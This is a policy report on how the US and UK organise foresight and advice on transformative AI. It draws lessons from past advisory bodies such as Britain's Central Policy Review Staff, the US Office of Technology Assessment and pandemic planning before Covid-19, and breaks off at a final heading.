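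The Justice Department has founded its own Super Intelligence Task Force. It coordinates prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and serves as the department's contact with the Force, according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bracewell. It also advises on legislation, but only on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

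Democrats have criticised the Force mainly for its lack of power. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no durable strategy backed by Congress's authority, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity, the Hindustan Times reported. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was unclear what authority the post carried or whether that authority extended to reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk.

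The administration replies that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Kupor said the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). Officials also believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards will influence companies, because boards have duties under securities law. Trump has consistently argued that new restrictions would hold American companies back in competing with China.

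Kupor has a point about rules, but the same reasoning counts against a temporary task force. If knowledge about AI changes so fast that a law passed in October would soon be obsolete, a report finished in February will age just as quickly, and someone would have to keep revising it. A permanent team of analysts could do that without regulating anyone, so a minister who agrees with Kupor about regulation has good reason to want such a team.

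Such a team would also have to work among people who disagree about oversight. Curi describes two camps around the Force. In one, Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quietly encourage some oversight. In the other, Michael worries that it would slow American companies down, as does David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who is leading the risk study.

### Britain's institute, taskforce and Cabinet committee

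Britain spends more than the United States on understanding AI models, and in 2026 it moved that work closer to the prime minister. The AI Security Institute, which ministers set up in 2023, has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. It tests the most powerful models before release. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute also convened more than a hundred experts to write the International AI Safety Report.

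In late November the Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Its researchers believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham received the letter over a weekend and read parts of it to a committee of MPs on the Monday, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI at the hearing.

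Few early warnings reach a head of government so fast. The letter may not be the only reason this one did, since a cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools. Still, the Institute had technical staff whom the prime minister trusted and a direct way to reach him, and a foresight unit would need both. The passages he read out were about control of the technology and did not mention what would happen to wages, tax revenue or benefits if it stayed under control and worked very well.

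As well as running laboratory tests, the Institute's researchers have studied AI's effects on people, for example by measuring how well chatbots change political opinions. A foresight unit should use this evidence about how society responds to AI, but the research doesn't address what the state should prepare for the 2030s.

The prime minister's AI Taskforce, which the UK government launched on 24 July 2026, has a different purpose. It directs and carries out the government's AI strategy and leads the spread of AI through public services. Lord Vallance chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce as a whole reports to the head of the civil service and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends Cabinet. It sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which has also taken over responsibility for the AI Security Institute. The launch announcement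 gave no staff numbers, budget or closing date.

Vallance knows what foresight is for, because he headed the Government Office for Science as Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023. But his new job is to get AI into use. A team that has to persuade hospitals to adopt AI this year will find it awkward to ask how Britain would fund them if every employer adopted it too.

A place at the centre also depends on the prime minister's interest. Burnham told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, LBC reported, but was now extremely relieved that he had. A less interested successor could reverse the arrangement without changing any law.

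The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham will chair the Cabinet committee himself. The committee's purpose is to realise the opportunities of AI while managing the technology safely. The announcement named no other members and gave no timetable. A Cabinet committee settles questions that involve several departments, so this one could decide who should prepare for a shrinking tax base, but it will depend on papers that officials write for it. The Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office mentioned no money for studying AI's longer-term effects on society.

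The Government Office for Science already does some of that studying. It has permanent foresight specialists, and its scenarios for 2030 cover society as well as technology. But the Office works on many subjects besides AI, and departments are still responsible for deciding what to prepare.

The AI and Future of Work Unit and the AI Economics Institute, both founded in 2026, also cover parts of the question. Anyone proposing a foresight unit in London should talk to both before advertising jobs.

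A review of what governments already have should also include outside advice. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026) gives ministers a think tank's view of how to handle the risks, but officials don't have to respond to it or turn it into a plan.

### The main bodies compared

The table is current as of 5 December 2026. The AI Security Institute's budget is an estimate based on a ratio reported by the Associated Press.

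| Body | Legal basis | Reports to | Staff and money | Main task | Deadline | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee (US) | Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act | Defence secretary; its report goes to Congress | At least 13 senior officials; no staff or budget of its own | Prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI and AGI | Report by 31 January 2027; expires 31 December 2027 | No public sign of a meeting by 30 June 2026 |
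| Super Intelligence Force (US) | President's announcement and a charter | President and his chief of staff | Senior officials with other full-time jobs; no budget announced | Coordinate federal work on AI and recommend policy | About 12 February 2027 | Three committees, a commissioned risk study, dates agreed with AI companies |
| Government Office for Science (UK) | Standing government office | Chief scientific adviser, who advises the prime minister and Cabinet | Permanent foresight staff; AI is one subject among many | Bring science and foresight into policy | None | *AI Scenarios 2030*, *The Futures Toolkit* |
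| AI Security Institute (UK) | Ministers' decision, 2023 | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | About $80 million a year | Test AI models and research their risks | Details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami | Model tests, the International AI Safety Report, the November letter |
| AI Taskforce (UK) | Prime minister's decision, July 2026 | Chair to the prime minister; Taskforce to the head of the civil service and the AI minister | No figures at launch | Carry out the AI strategy and spread AI in public services | None announced | No report promised at launch |
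| Cabinet committee on AI (UK) | Prime minister's decision, November 2026 | The prime minister chairs it | Ministers; no budget announced | Realise AI's opportunities and manage it safely | None announced | None yet; announced five days earlier |

### Who studies how society would change

In Washington, the question about falling wages would probably go to the Department of Labor, because the Super Intelligence Force sends material on economic effects there. That department runs training and employment programmes but has no authority over taxes. The Force and the Justice Department coordinate, CAISI tests models, and the steering committee has a foresight task limited to defence. The Labor Department may have economists who could begin the work. A founder should ask who receives the Force's material and what that person is supposed to do with it.

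The British government could get further with the question. The Office for Budget Responsibility has already calculated the loss of revenue. The AI Security Institute could judge which tasks AI is likely to take over, the AI Economics Institute could compare taxes, and the Future of Work Unit could study what would help people who lose their jobs. The Government Office for Science could supply the scenarios. The Cabinet committee could make a decision if all of this were in one paper. But none of these bodies exists mainly to write that paper, keep it up to date and tell ministers which preparations have to start first.

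Britain therefore needs less new research capacity than the United States does. A small group serving the Cabinet committee, with staff on loan from the Government Office for Science and the AI Security Institute, might be enough. It should not be part of the AI Taskforce, whose leaders have a strategy to defend.

The American gap is wider, but December 2026 is too early to design a unit to fill it. The steering committee and the Force both have to report within the next ten weeks, and either could propose permanent staff. If the reports contain only policies and recommendations, Congress could add a few analysts and regular briefings to the steering committee before it expires. The analysts could cover the military questions, but someone outside the Pentagon would still have to work on taxes, jobs and public services.

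## Lessons from policy and technology advice units

In 1983, Margaret Thatcher closed a small group of analysts who served the whole British Cabinet. In 1995, the US Congress stopped funding its own office for studying new technology. Comparable bodies in Singapore and Finland have lasted for decades.

### Britain's Central Policy Review Staff

Edward Heath's government announced the Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS) in October 1970, and the unit started work in 1971. Its job was to help ministers see the government's policies as a whole and think about problems early. According to The National Archives' *Central Policy Review Staff*, the unit had no legal basis or terms of reference, so its first head, Lord Rothschild, largely decided what it did. He chose the first staff, about half of them from business, universities and consultancy. They worked in the Cabinet Office and advised ministers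 collectively, not just the prime minister.

The Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS) never had more than twenty members, according to The Critic's *No thinking, please, we're British!*, but Thatcher gave Parliament a figure of 32 (Hansard, *Central Policy Review Staff manpower*). The higher figure may include secretaries. The CPRS cost £1.1 million in 1982–83, its last full year, more than in any earlier year even after adjusting for inflation.

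Heath, the CPRS's patron, lost office in early 1974. His successor, Harold Wilson, kept the CPRS but set up his own Policy Unit in Downing Street, and most senior ministers hired personal advisers. From then on the CPRS mostly studied separate, often unrelated subjects instead of the government's overall strategy.

Its best-known paper began with a question much like the one about falling wages and tax revenue. In the summer of 1982, officials drew up two scenarios for public spending up to 1990–91. Both projected more spending than ministers wanted. Thatcher asked the CPRS for ways to cut spending in the longer term, according to a Treasury briefing in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1982). The options included private health insurance, charges for schools and universities, and no longer raising benefits automatically with prices.

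The chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, wanted the Cabinet only to commission further studies, due in spring 1983, and to make no big new spending commitments in the meantime. According to his speaking notes, spending decisions have a long lead time, so ministers who wanted to influence the end of the decade had to begin at once. Thatcher, already worried about leaks, had some of the specific suggestions amended and thought Howe's side should lobby Cabinet colleagues before the meeting.

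The Cabinet met on 9 September. The CPRS had written that for most people the health option "would represent the abolition of the NHS", Britain's tax-funded health service. The Independent recounts that Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, later called the meeting the nearest thing to a Cabinet riot in Thatcher's time. It reports that after the meeting, ministers who opposed her economic policies leaked details to The Economist, which published them on 18 September.

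By mid-October, before the follow-up work was due, the government had publicly promised to keep financing the NHS largely from taxation. A study meant to widen its choices had led it to rule one out publicly. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1982), the economist Lord Kaldor cited press reports that keeping social services at their existing scale could require a basic income tax rate of 45 per cent instead of 30. He suspected very pessimistic growth assumptions and asked to see them, but the minister would not commit to publishing anything more. Official files released decades later show that Thatcher kept pursuing the options in private after Downing Street said it had shelved them, according to Holyrood's *Margaret Thatcher secretly entertained proposals to privatise the NHS*.

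The leak was probably not the only reason Thatcher abolished the CPRS. Her economic adviser Alan Walters had complained a week before the Cabinet meeting that the unit's proposals on unemployment were old and imprecise, according to the file summaries in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013). That autumn Thatcher also disliked its work on trade unions, pensions and state monopolies. In late November she wrote that "for what they are doing, they have far too many staff". She announced the unit's abolition on 16 June 1983, a week after winning a general election.

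Thatcher said publicly that others now did the CPRS's work, since departments had their own planning units, the Cabinet Office secretariat had grown, and ministers had special advisers (Hansard, 1983). Her biographer Charles Moore, cited in The Critic, adds that she wanted a unit that worked directly for her and thought the CPRS too slow. The budgets fit Moore's account better than hers. Closing the CPRS saved £1.1 million a year, while spending on her Policy Unit rose by only about £61,000 the next year, according to Hansard (1988). Only two CPRS staff moved to the Policy Unit. Unless departments expanded a great deal, most of the capacity for long-term work at the centre disappeared.

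### The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit

Later prime ministers missed that capacity. In the Institute for Government's *Strategy Unit RIP*, Jill Rutter recalls that when she worked in John Major's Policy Unit in the 1990s, eight people covered all of domestic policy and spent their time on the crises of the day. Tony Blair built his own teams after 1997, and in 2002 he merged two of them into the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit to study long-term problems, especially those that cut across departments. Civil servants on loan worked there with people from companies, universities and think tanks, and the unit eventually grew very large.

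Its study of disability shows how such work can lead to a government decision. In January 2005 the unit recommended a new Office for Disability Issues inside the Department for Work and Pensions. The government set up the office, which coordinated disability policy and reported regularly on progress against every recommendation, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Public Administration Select Committee's Second Report* (2007). This is the government's account of its own success, and although it shows that officials acted, it doesn't show whether disabled people were better off.

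Former members of the unit were less satisfied. Several told the Institute for Government that much of their work had been wasted, and one described projects that ended up in departments "dead as dodos", as Rutter wrote in the New Statesman. The disability study may have fared better because its main recommendation created a team to carry out the others, instead of leaving them to busy officials.

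When David Cameron took office in 2010, the civil service offered him the unit, but he had no issues for it to work on, and it closed six months later. Cameron had arrived with a full programme and needed people to carry it out. The closure does not seem to have required a leak or a failed study. Rutter herself thought that breaking up the unit might make sense in the short term. By 2013, after a review by the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the government had set up a small central team to resume horizon scanning.

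The Institute for Government blames the way Blair set up his units, as rivals to the regular Cabinet Office machinery. It proposes making long-term policy work part of the support that the head of the civil service offers every new prime minister. Its *Centre Forward* found that new leaders tend either to copy what they remember from their party's last time in power or to react against their predecessor. A standing offer might help with both problems. But Thatcher closed the CPRS even though it had worked inside the Cabinet Office from the beginning.

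### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to help it identify the good and bad effects of new technologies early. Members were tired of depending on the president's experts, who often testified in favour of programmes their own agencies wanted to run. OTA set out the options without recommending one, so members could use its work without feeling they were being told how to vote.

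The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) consisted of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and the director, who had no vote. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a study. In the 1995 budget year, OTA had $21.3 million and up to 143 permanent staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. AIP (2007) gives a figure of about 200 employees, which probably includes contractors, whom OTA used heavily.

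OTA's most disputed study was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The 1984 study, by the physicist Ashton Carter, cast doubt on whether the technology could do what Reagan hoped. Experts from the missile programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed its technical accuracy. OTA's director then asked three analysts to review it. They commended Carter's work and advised against withdrawing it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, and accused OTA staff of putting politics ahead of balance.

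The shield that Reagan described never went into service, which supports Carter's doubts. But Congress went on funding the programme, and it is hard to show that the study changed any decision. Its effect on OTA's reputation is clearer, since Senator Jesse Helms cited the controversy in 1988 as proof that the office was no longer objective. Heritage had particularly criticised studies that the two-party board had neither requested nor reviewed, so the board's approval might have given this one some protection.

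In 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress. They wanted to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff, and in 1995 they ended OTA's funding. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said that OTA had done "a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. One proposal would have saved most of OTA by moving it into the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the move never happened.

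Critics also complained about OTA's speed, since its reports could take 18 months or more and some came out after Congress had made its decision. Many Republicans thought the office supplied scientific cover for liberal policies. Because ordinary members could not commission a study, few of them had a personal reason to defend it. In 1995, the House had not appointed its half of the board. The Congressional Research Service thinks these criticisms probably helped make the closure possible, but nobody can say whether a faster OTA would have survived a majority looking for things to cut.

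Later events cast doubt on the argument that others could do OTA's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had produced only 16 by April 2020. OTA had produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, though many were short papers. In 2019 GAO created a larger science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to as many as 140.

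Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after inflation, but the final law left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, and late that year Representative Mark Takano still planned to introduce a new bill, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). OTA needs the trust of both parties, so it would be vulnerable if only one wanted it back. In March 2026 Wilson (2026) proposed a different body to the House, an Office of Congressional Capacity and Technology, after finding that congressional staff felt behind on AI and unsure what they were allowed to use. Such an office could usefully help staff with AI tools, but it would not replace OTA's studies.

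### Singapore and Finland

Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s, and in 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office. In 2009 it added the Centre for Strategic Futures, a small think tank within the civil service that looks for emerging risks and trains officials in foresight. Its main patrons have been senior civil servants, above all Peter Ho, who led the civil service when the Centre opened and later advised it.

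The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no opposition has taken power and removed the previous government's advisers, which is how the Strategy Unit and OTA ended. The backing of permanent officials probably also helped the Centre survive, but we can't tell from Singapore whether this would have been enough after a change of party. Much of the Centre's work stays inside government, so outsiders can't easily trace its questions to decisions.

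Finland is a better test of survival because its governing parties have changed many times. Its parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993 to respond to a government report on the country's long-term prospects, and made the committee permanent in 2000. Seventeen members of parliament from different parties sit on it. The government submits a new report on the future once each parliamentary term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Politicians therefore both sponsor the work and take part in it, and the committee continues when elections change its members.

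The committee may have lasted so long partly because it threatens so little. It doesn't normally handle bills and can't move money between ministries, so a minister who dislikes its conclusions can safely ignore them. The regular exchange of reports proves that the government and parliament discuss the future, but not that this changes what either of them decides. Better evidence would be a budget or law that ministers changed because of the committee's work, with some reason to think they wouldn't have changed it anyway.

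### Why the Vaccine Taskforce is a poor guide

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 to secure vaccines against Covid-19. Kate Bingham, an investor in biotechnology companies, led it for most of that year and reported to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so the taskforce bought several kinds. By the end of the year it had agreements for seven vaccines, and on 8 December a British patient received the first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial. Permanent public bodies later took over the taskforce's work.

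The taskforce shows that outsiders with the prime minister's support can act very fast once a government knows what it wants. Ministers understandably want to copy it, but it had billions to spend, one goal that nearly everyone shared, and results that anyone could count within months. A foresight unit has none of these advantages, and its best advice may concern a crisis that never happens.

The Vaccine Taskforce may not even be typical of delivery units. The Institute for Government's *Many 'delivery units' fail to live up to expectations* describes a growing list of countries where such units have disappointed their leaders, and stresses the importance of strong political backing, a narrow task and careful hiring. Studying only the Vaccine Taskforce would miss those disappointments.

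### What the cases have in common

All three closures followed the arrival of leaders who had not created the unit, although the delay varied a great deal.

| Body | Original patron | When the patron lost power | What happened to the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Policy Review Staff | Edward Heath | 1974 | Thatcher closed it nine years later |
| Strategy Unit | Tony Blair | 2007 | Cameron's government closed it three years later |
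| Office of Technology Assessment | Democratic majority in the House | January 1995 | Congress ended its funding within a year |
| Singapore's scenario office and Centre for Strategic Futures | Senior civil servants under one governing party | The party is still in power | The work continues |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Members of parliament from several parties | No single patron to lose | It has survived many changes of government |

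Losing a patron is dangerous for a unit, but the unit can survive. The CPRS worked under three more prime ministers after Heath, one of whom, James Callaghan, later called it "invaluable". Sharing control between the parties doesn't guarantee survival, since Congress closed OTA even though its board was evenly split. Finland's committee may have lasted for other reasons, such as its low cost, its limited powers or the country's habit of coalition government.

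A basis in law also protects a unit less than one might expect. Congress closed OTA in a single budget even though a detailed law had established it. The office's name and rules remained in law, but its analysts lost their jobs.

Both Thatcher and Packard argued that others already did the work. A new leader can easily say this of any advice unit, since several departments will always have studied some part of its subject. The claim is sometimes true, and a unit that can't name a question it alone has answered will struggle to refute it. OTA had a distinctive product but was still closed.

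Speed is a harder problem. Critics complained that both OTA and the CPRS worked too slowly for politicians. The Downing Street Policy Unit had the opposite problem. Wilson founded it in 1974 to help with long-term strategy, and it still existed fifty years later, according to the History of Government blog's *Filling the hole in the centre* (2024). But the eight people who worked there in Rutter's time were too busy for long-term work. A unit can stay popular by helping so much with immediate problems that it stops doing the job it was founded to do.

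These cases do not establish why some advice units survive and others close. There are only five, apart from the Vaccine Taskforce, and they are well known partly because their endings were dramatic or their survival unusual. Several possible causes also coincided. In 1995 OTA faced a new majority, a drive to cut spending and years of complaints about bias, and their effects cannot be separated because no comparable unit faced only one of them. Much of the testimony comes from people who worked in these units or closed them, and who have reputations to defend.

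Less famous cases could change these conclusions. Britain's Government Consulting Hub, an in-house consultancy that began with about sixty staff, opened in May 2021 and closed in January 2023. The Critic reports that departments preferred to keep hiring outside consultants. The unit failed for lack of customers, which is a different danger from a hostile new prime minister and might be far more common. To find out, a researcher would have to list every advice unit that a group of governments founded over several decades and compare those that closed with those that survived.

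## Lessons from foresight in defence, intelligence and pandemic planning

Analysts in defence, intelligence and public health study dangers that may never occur, as a foresight unit on transformative AI would. Some of those dangers have occurred, so we can compare what the analysts wrote beforehand with what happened.

Governments can fail to prepare for a danger in three ways: nobody imagines it, people imagine it but do not believe it is likely or serious enough to prepare for, or they believe it is but still do not prepare. Which failure occurred matters when designing a foresight unit, because writing longer reports will not help if the government ignored good ones.

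### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The US defence department opened its Office of Net Assessment in 1973. "Net assessment" means comparing a country with its rivals to find threats and opportunities early. The director had to assess the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American forces against those of other countries (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, *Department of Defense Key Officials*, 2026). Andrew Marshall, a strategist from RAND, held the post under eight presidents, from November 1973 until January 2015, when he was 93.

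Marshall's work on the Soviet Union shows the method most clearly. A count of tanks made the Soviet army look stronger than NATO's forces in central Europe. A net assessment also covered how the balance was changing, how each side would fight, and how much each side's forces cost. Marshall suspected that the CIA had badly underestimated the cost to the Soviet economy. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had assumed. The number of tanks was unchanged, but it now seemed that Moscow might not be able to afford its army indefinitely. American programmes that forced the Soviet Union to spend even more therefore became more attractive.

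A unit on transformative AI could use the same method to compare the pace of AI with the pace of the state's own preparations.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year, according to CNAS (2025), a defence think tank in Washington. Much of that money paid for outside studies. One contractor, The Dupuy Institute, examined the influence of Soviet military thinking on China (*The Closing of OSD Net Assessment*, 2025). Buying research let a small team cover many subjects and drop the unproductive ones.

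CNAS credits the office with foreseeing, several decades ahead, the return of rivalry between great powers, and China's military challenge in particular. The New York Times (2025) also links it to Air-Sea Battle, a concept for fighting China with closely coordinated air and naval forces. The Pentagon set up an office to develop that concept in 2011, which is fairly good evidence that the work reached decision-makers. That influence does not show that the concept was sound, and critics feared that its strikes on the Chinese mainland could lead to nuclear war.

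The rest of the record is hard to check. Many of the studies were highly classified, and some went to only one or two readers, as the political scientist Eliot Cohen wrote in a passage quoted by The New York Times. Much of the praise comes from former staff. Andrew Krepinevich, who wrote the CNAS account, is one of them, and former colleagues of his work in defence think tanks all over Washington, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Think Tank Moved in Org Chart Shuffle* (2013). They may well be right about China, but outsiders can't see how many other classified predictions proved wrong.

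Secrecy also made the office's spending hard to defend. Senator Charles Grassley attacked studies such as a workshop report on Americans as a "warlike people" and research that claimed to find signs of autism in the way Vladimir Putin moved. The office had also paid more than $1 million to Stefan Halper, an academic who was an FBI informant during the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office had not kept proper records of Halper's work. In 2020 Grassley proposed cutting the office's budget to $10 million a year. An office that takes on risky research will always pay for some studies that look foolish later, but without records nobody can tell which were reasonable risks and which were waste.

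The Office of Net Assessment was threatened with closure in 2013, when budgets were tight. Supporters in Congress defended it and it survived, but it lost its direct line to the defence secretary, Roll Call reported. On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its closure. His memo moved all the staff to other jobs and cancelled the related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Dupuy Institute noted that Hegseth wanted a proposal for a replacement within 30 days. Lubin's *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (2025) reported that the Pentagon promised a plan to rebuild the office to fit its new priorities. Senator Jack Reed condemned the closure, while Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed it.

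Politics probably played a part. The day after the memo, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, sees this accusation as support for the suspicion that politics was involved. The Halper contracts had given the new administration a reason to distrust the office, even though it mainly studied China, which the administration wanted the Pentagon to concentrate on.

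In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office with a lower rank and a smaller budget, but in June 2026 the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office still listed the director's post as abolished. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has no analysts, and the restored office would be an obvious source if it has any to spare.

### Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council writes long-range assessments for the whole US intelligence community. From 1997 it publicly released a report called *Global Trends* every four or five years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. Most editions came out in the months after a presidential election, so that a new administration could read them before settling its plans. For the January 2017 edition, the council consulted about 2,500 people in some 35 countries.

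Several editions covered pandemics. The November 2008 edition described a new and severe respiratory disease with no good treatment. It listed bird flu as the most likely cause but also named the SARS coronavirus. It described an outbreak that would probably start somewhere like China or Southeast Asia, and noted that travellers without symptoms could carry the disease to other continents. The 2012 edition warned that such a disease could kill millions of people worldwide in under six months. In one scenario of the 2017 edition, a pandemic in 2023 cut travel and slowed world trade.

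These passages are impressive, but they don't show that the authors could predict which danger would occur. The 2012 edition listed a pandemic as one of eight possible shocks, alongside a collapse of the European Union, a solar storm and a democratic China. Only the pandemic had clearly happened by 2020. Preparing for all eight would have been expensive, and the report did not give the probability of each.

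*Global Trends* had many readers in universities, companies and other governments, but it is much harder to find a stockpile, law or budget that an American administration changed because of it. The reports deliberately made no recommendations, and no department had to reply to them, so a health official could agree with the whole 2008 edition without acting on it.

The latest edition of *Global Trends* never appeared. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's two most senior officials. One of them, Maria Langan-Riekhof, was appointed during Trump's first term to lead the Strategic Futures Group, the team that produced *Global Trends*, according to TVC News' *U.S. DNI Tulsi Gabbard dismisses top intel officials to curb weaponisation*. In August, Gabbard announced that she would cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)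 by more than 40 per cent, saving over $700 million a year (ODNI, 2025). She closed the Strategic Futures Group as part of these cuts. In a fact sheet on the cuts, ODNI described the group's main role as producing one report every four years.

Gabbard's staff reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards to promote a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials said instead that the report was eliminated because its material on climate change was awkward for an administration that supports fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, called the decision censorship in an opinion piece reposted by QOSHE as *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. Without the draft, outsiders can't judge which account is right. But any honest survey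 of the next 20 years will include something the government of the day would rather not read. An AI unit would run the same risk if it published a scenario of mass unemployment while ministers were promising new jobs.

Gabbard has since left, and an acting director cut the office's staff further, according to Defense One. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, now heads the organisation that closed its long-range forecasting team.

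### A plan built around influenza

Britain took pandemics seriously. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In October 2019 an international index of health security ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind the United States.

Britain's 2011 plan for an influenza pandemic was based on a "reasonable worst case" in which half the population fell ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those who fell ill died. In a population of about 66 million, that meant some 820,000 deaths. The planners assumed that a new influenza virus would spread too fast to be stopped. The state would therefore treat the sick, keep essential services going and wait four to six months for a vaccine. The government bought medicines in preparation, spending £424 million on the antiviral drug Tamiflu alone.

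Several of these assumptions failed at once in 2020. Tamiflu does not work against coronaviruses, and no vaccine was available until December. The plan contained nothing on closing most of the economy or ordering healthy people to stay at home, so ministers had to work out a lockdown in a few weeks. Nobody had built a system for mass testing and contact tracing either, which would have been of little use against a virus that nobody expected to be able to stop. In February 2020 England's public health agency could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week.

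That gap was more harmful because people without symptoms could spread the virus. Suppose that each infected person infects three others on average, and that 40 per cent of this transmission happens before symptoms begin. Even if everyone isolates perfectly as soon as symptoms begin, each case still leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new ones, and the epidemic keeps growing. If tracing finds contacts early enough to prevent half of the remaining transmission, the figure falls to 0.6 and the epidemic shrinks. A country that can trace only five cases a week can't do this once it has thousands.

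The assumption that spread could not be stopped did more damage than spread by people without symptoms, because it removed the reason to build the means of stopping transmission. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* attributes the failure of the response to symptomless spread alone. But people can also pass on influenza before they feel ill, and *Global Trends* had mentioned travellers without symptoms in 2008.

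Officials had considered other diseases, but only on a small scale. In the 2017 risk register, they expected that a new infectious disease other than influenza would make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that had killed 38 people in South Korea the year before. Participants asked for work on quarantine and for a study of how South Korea traced contacts. After MERS, South Korea changed its laws so that it could approve tests and trace contacts quickly. It recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain. Other differences contributed to this gap, but South Korea's example shows that it was practical for a government to prepare for a coronavirus.

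### Exercise Cygnus

Britain's largest pandemic rehearsal before Covid-19 was Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016. Over three days, about 950 people from ministries, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week, when no vaccine was yet available and 200,000 to 400,000 deaths were expected.

The official report, finished in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Local officials doubted, for example, that care homes could take in the patients hospitals would have to discharge to free beds. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes within a month, many of them without a test. Care home owners could have used the report's warning in 2017, but the government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had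 obtained a copy.

Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 officials counted eight as complete and 14 as unfinished. The government had set up a board in 2017 to carry out the work, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018, while many of the civil servants responsible for emergencies were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Defenders of this use of staff argue that the Brexit preparations also strengthened medicine supplies and trained people who were useful in 2020. The preparations may have had those benefits, but they left the plans for care homes unfinished.

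After Exercise Cygnus, officials completed one piece of work that shows how useful the rest might have been: a draft bill with emergency powers for an influenza pandemic. They adapted it for the new virus in early 2020, and the Coronavirus Act passed through Parliament in six days that March. Drafting the bill in advance saved time, although fear of the virus probably also sped its passage. That speed left members very little time to examine broad new powers.

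Carrying out all 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 pandemic flu exercise, would still not have given the country mass testing. The exercise began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody had to decide whether to contain it. It shared the pandemic plan's main assumption that the virus would spread widely, and the number of completed recommendations measures only how far the government followed the exercise's advice. Designers of AI crisis exercises should consider which decisions their starting point leaves out.

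The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reached a similar view in its first report in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, that responsibility was spread over too many bodies, and that governments had repeatedly failed to act on the lessons of exercises. It also criticised ministers for not asking their advisers enough questions, and advisers for thinking too much alike. Its ten recommendations included ending reliance on a single worst-case scenario, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the findings, and creating an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for emergencies. Britain held a large exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025.

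### Crimson Contagion and the White House directorate

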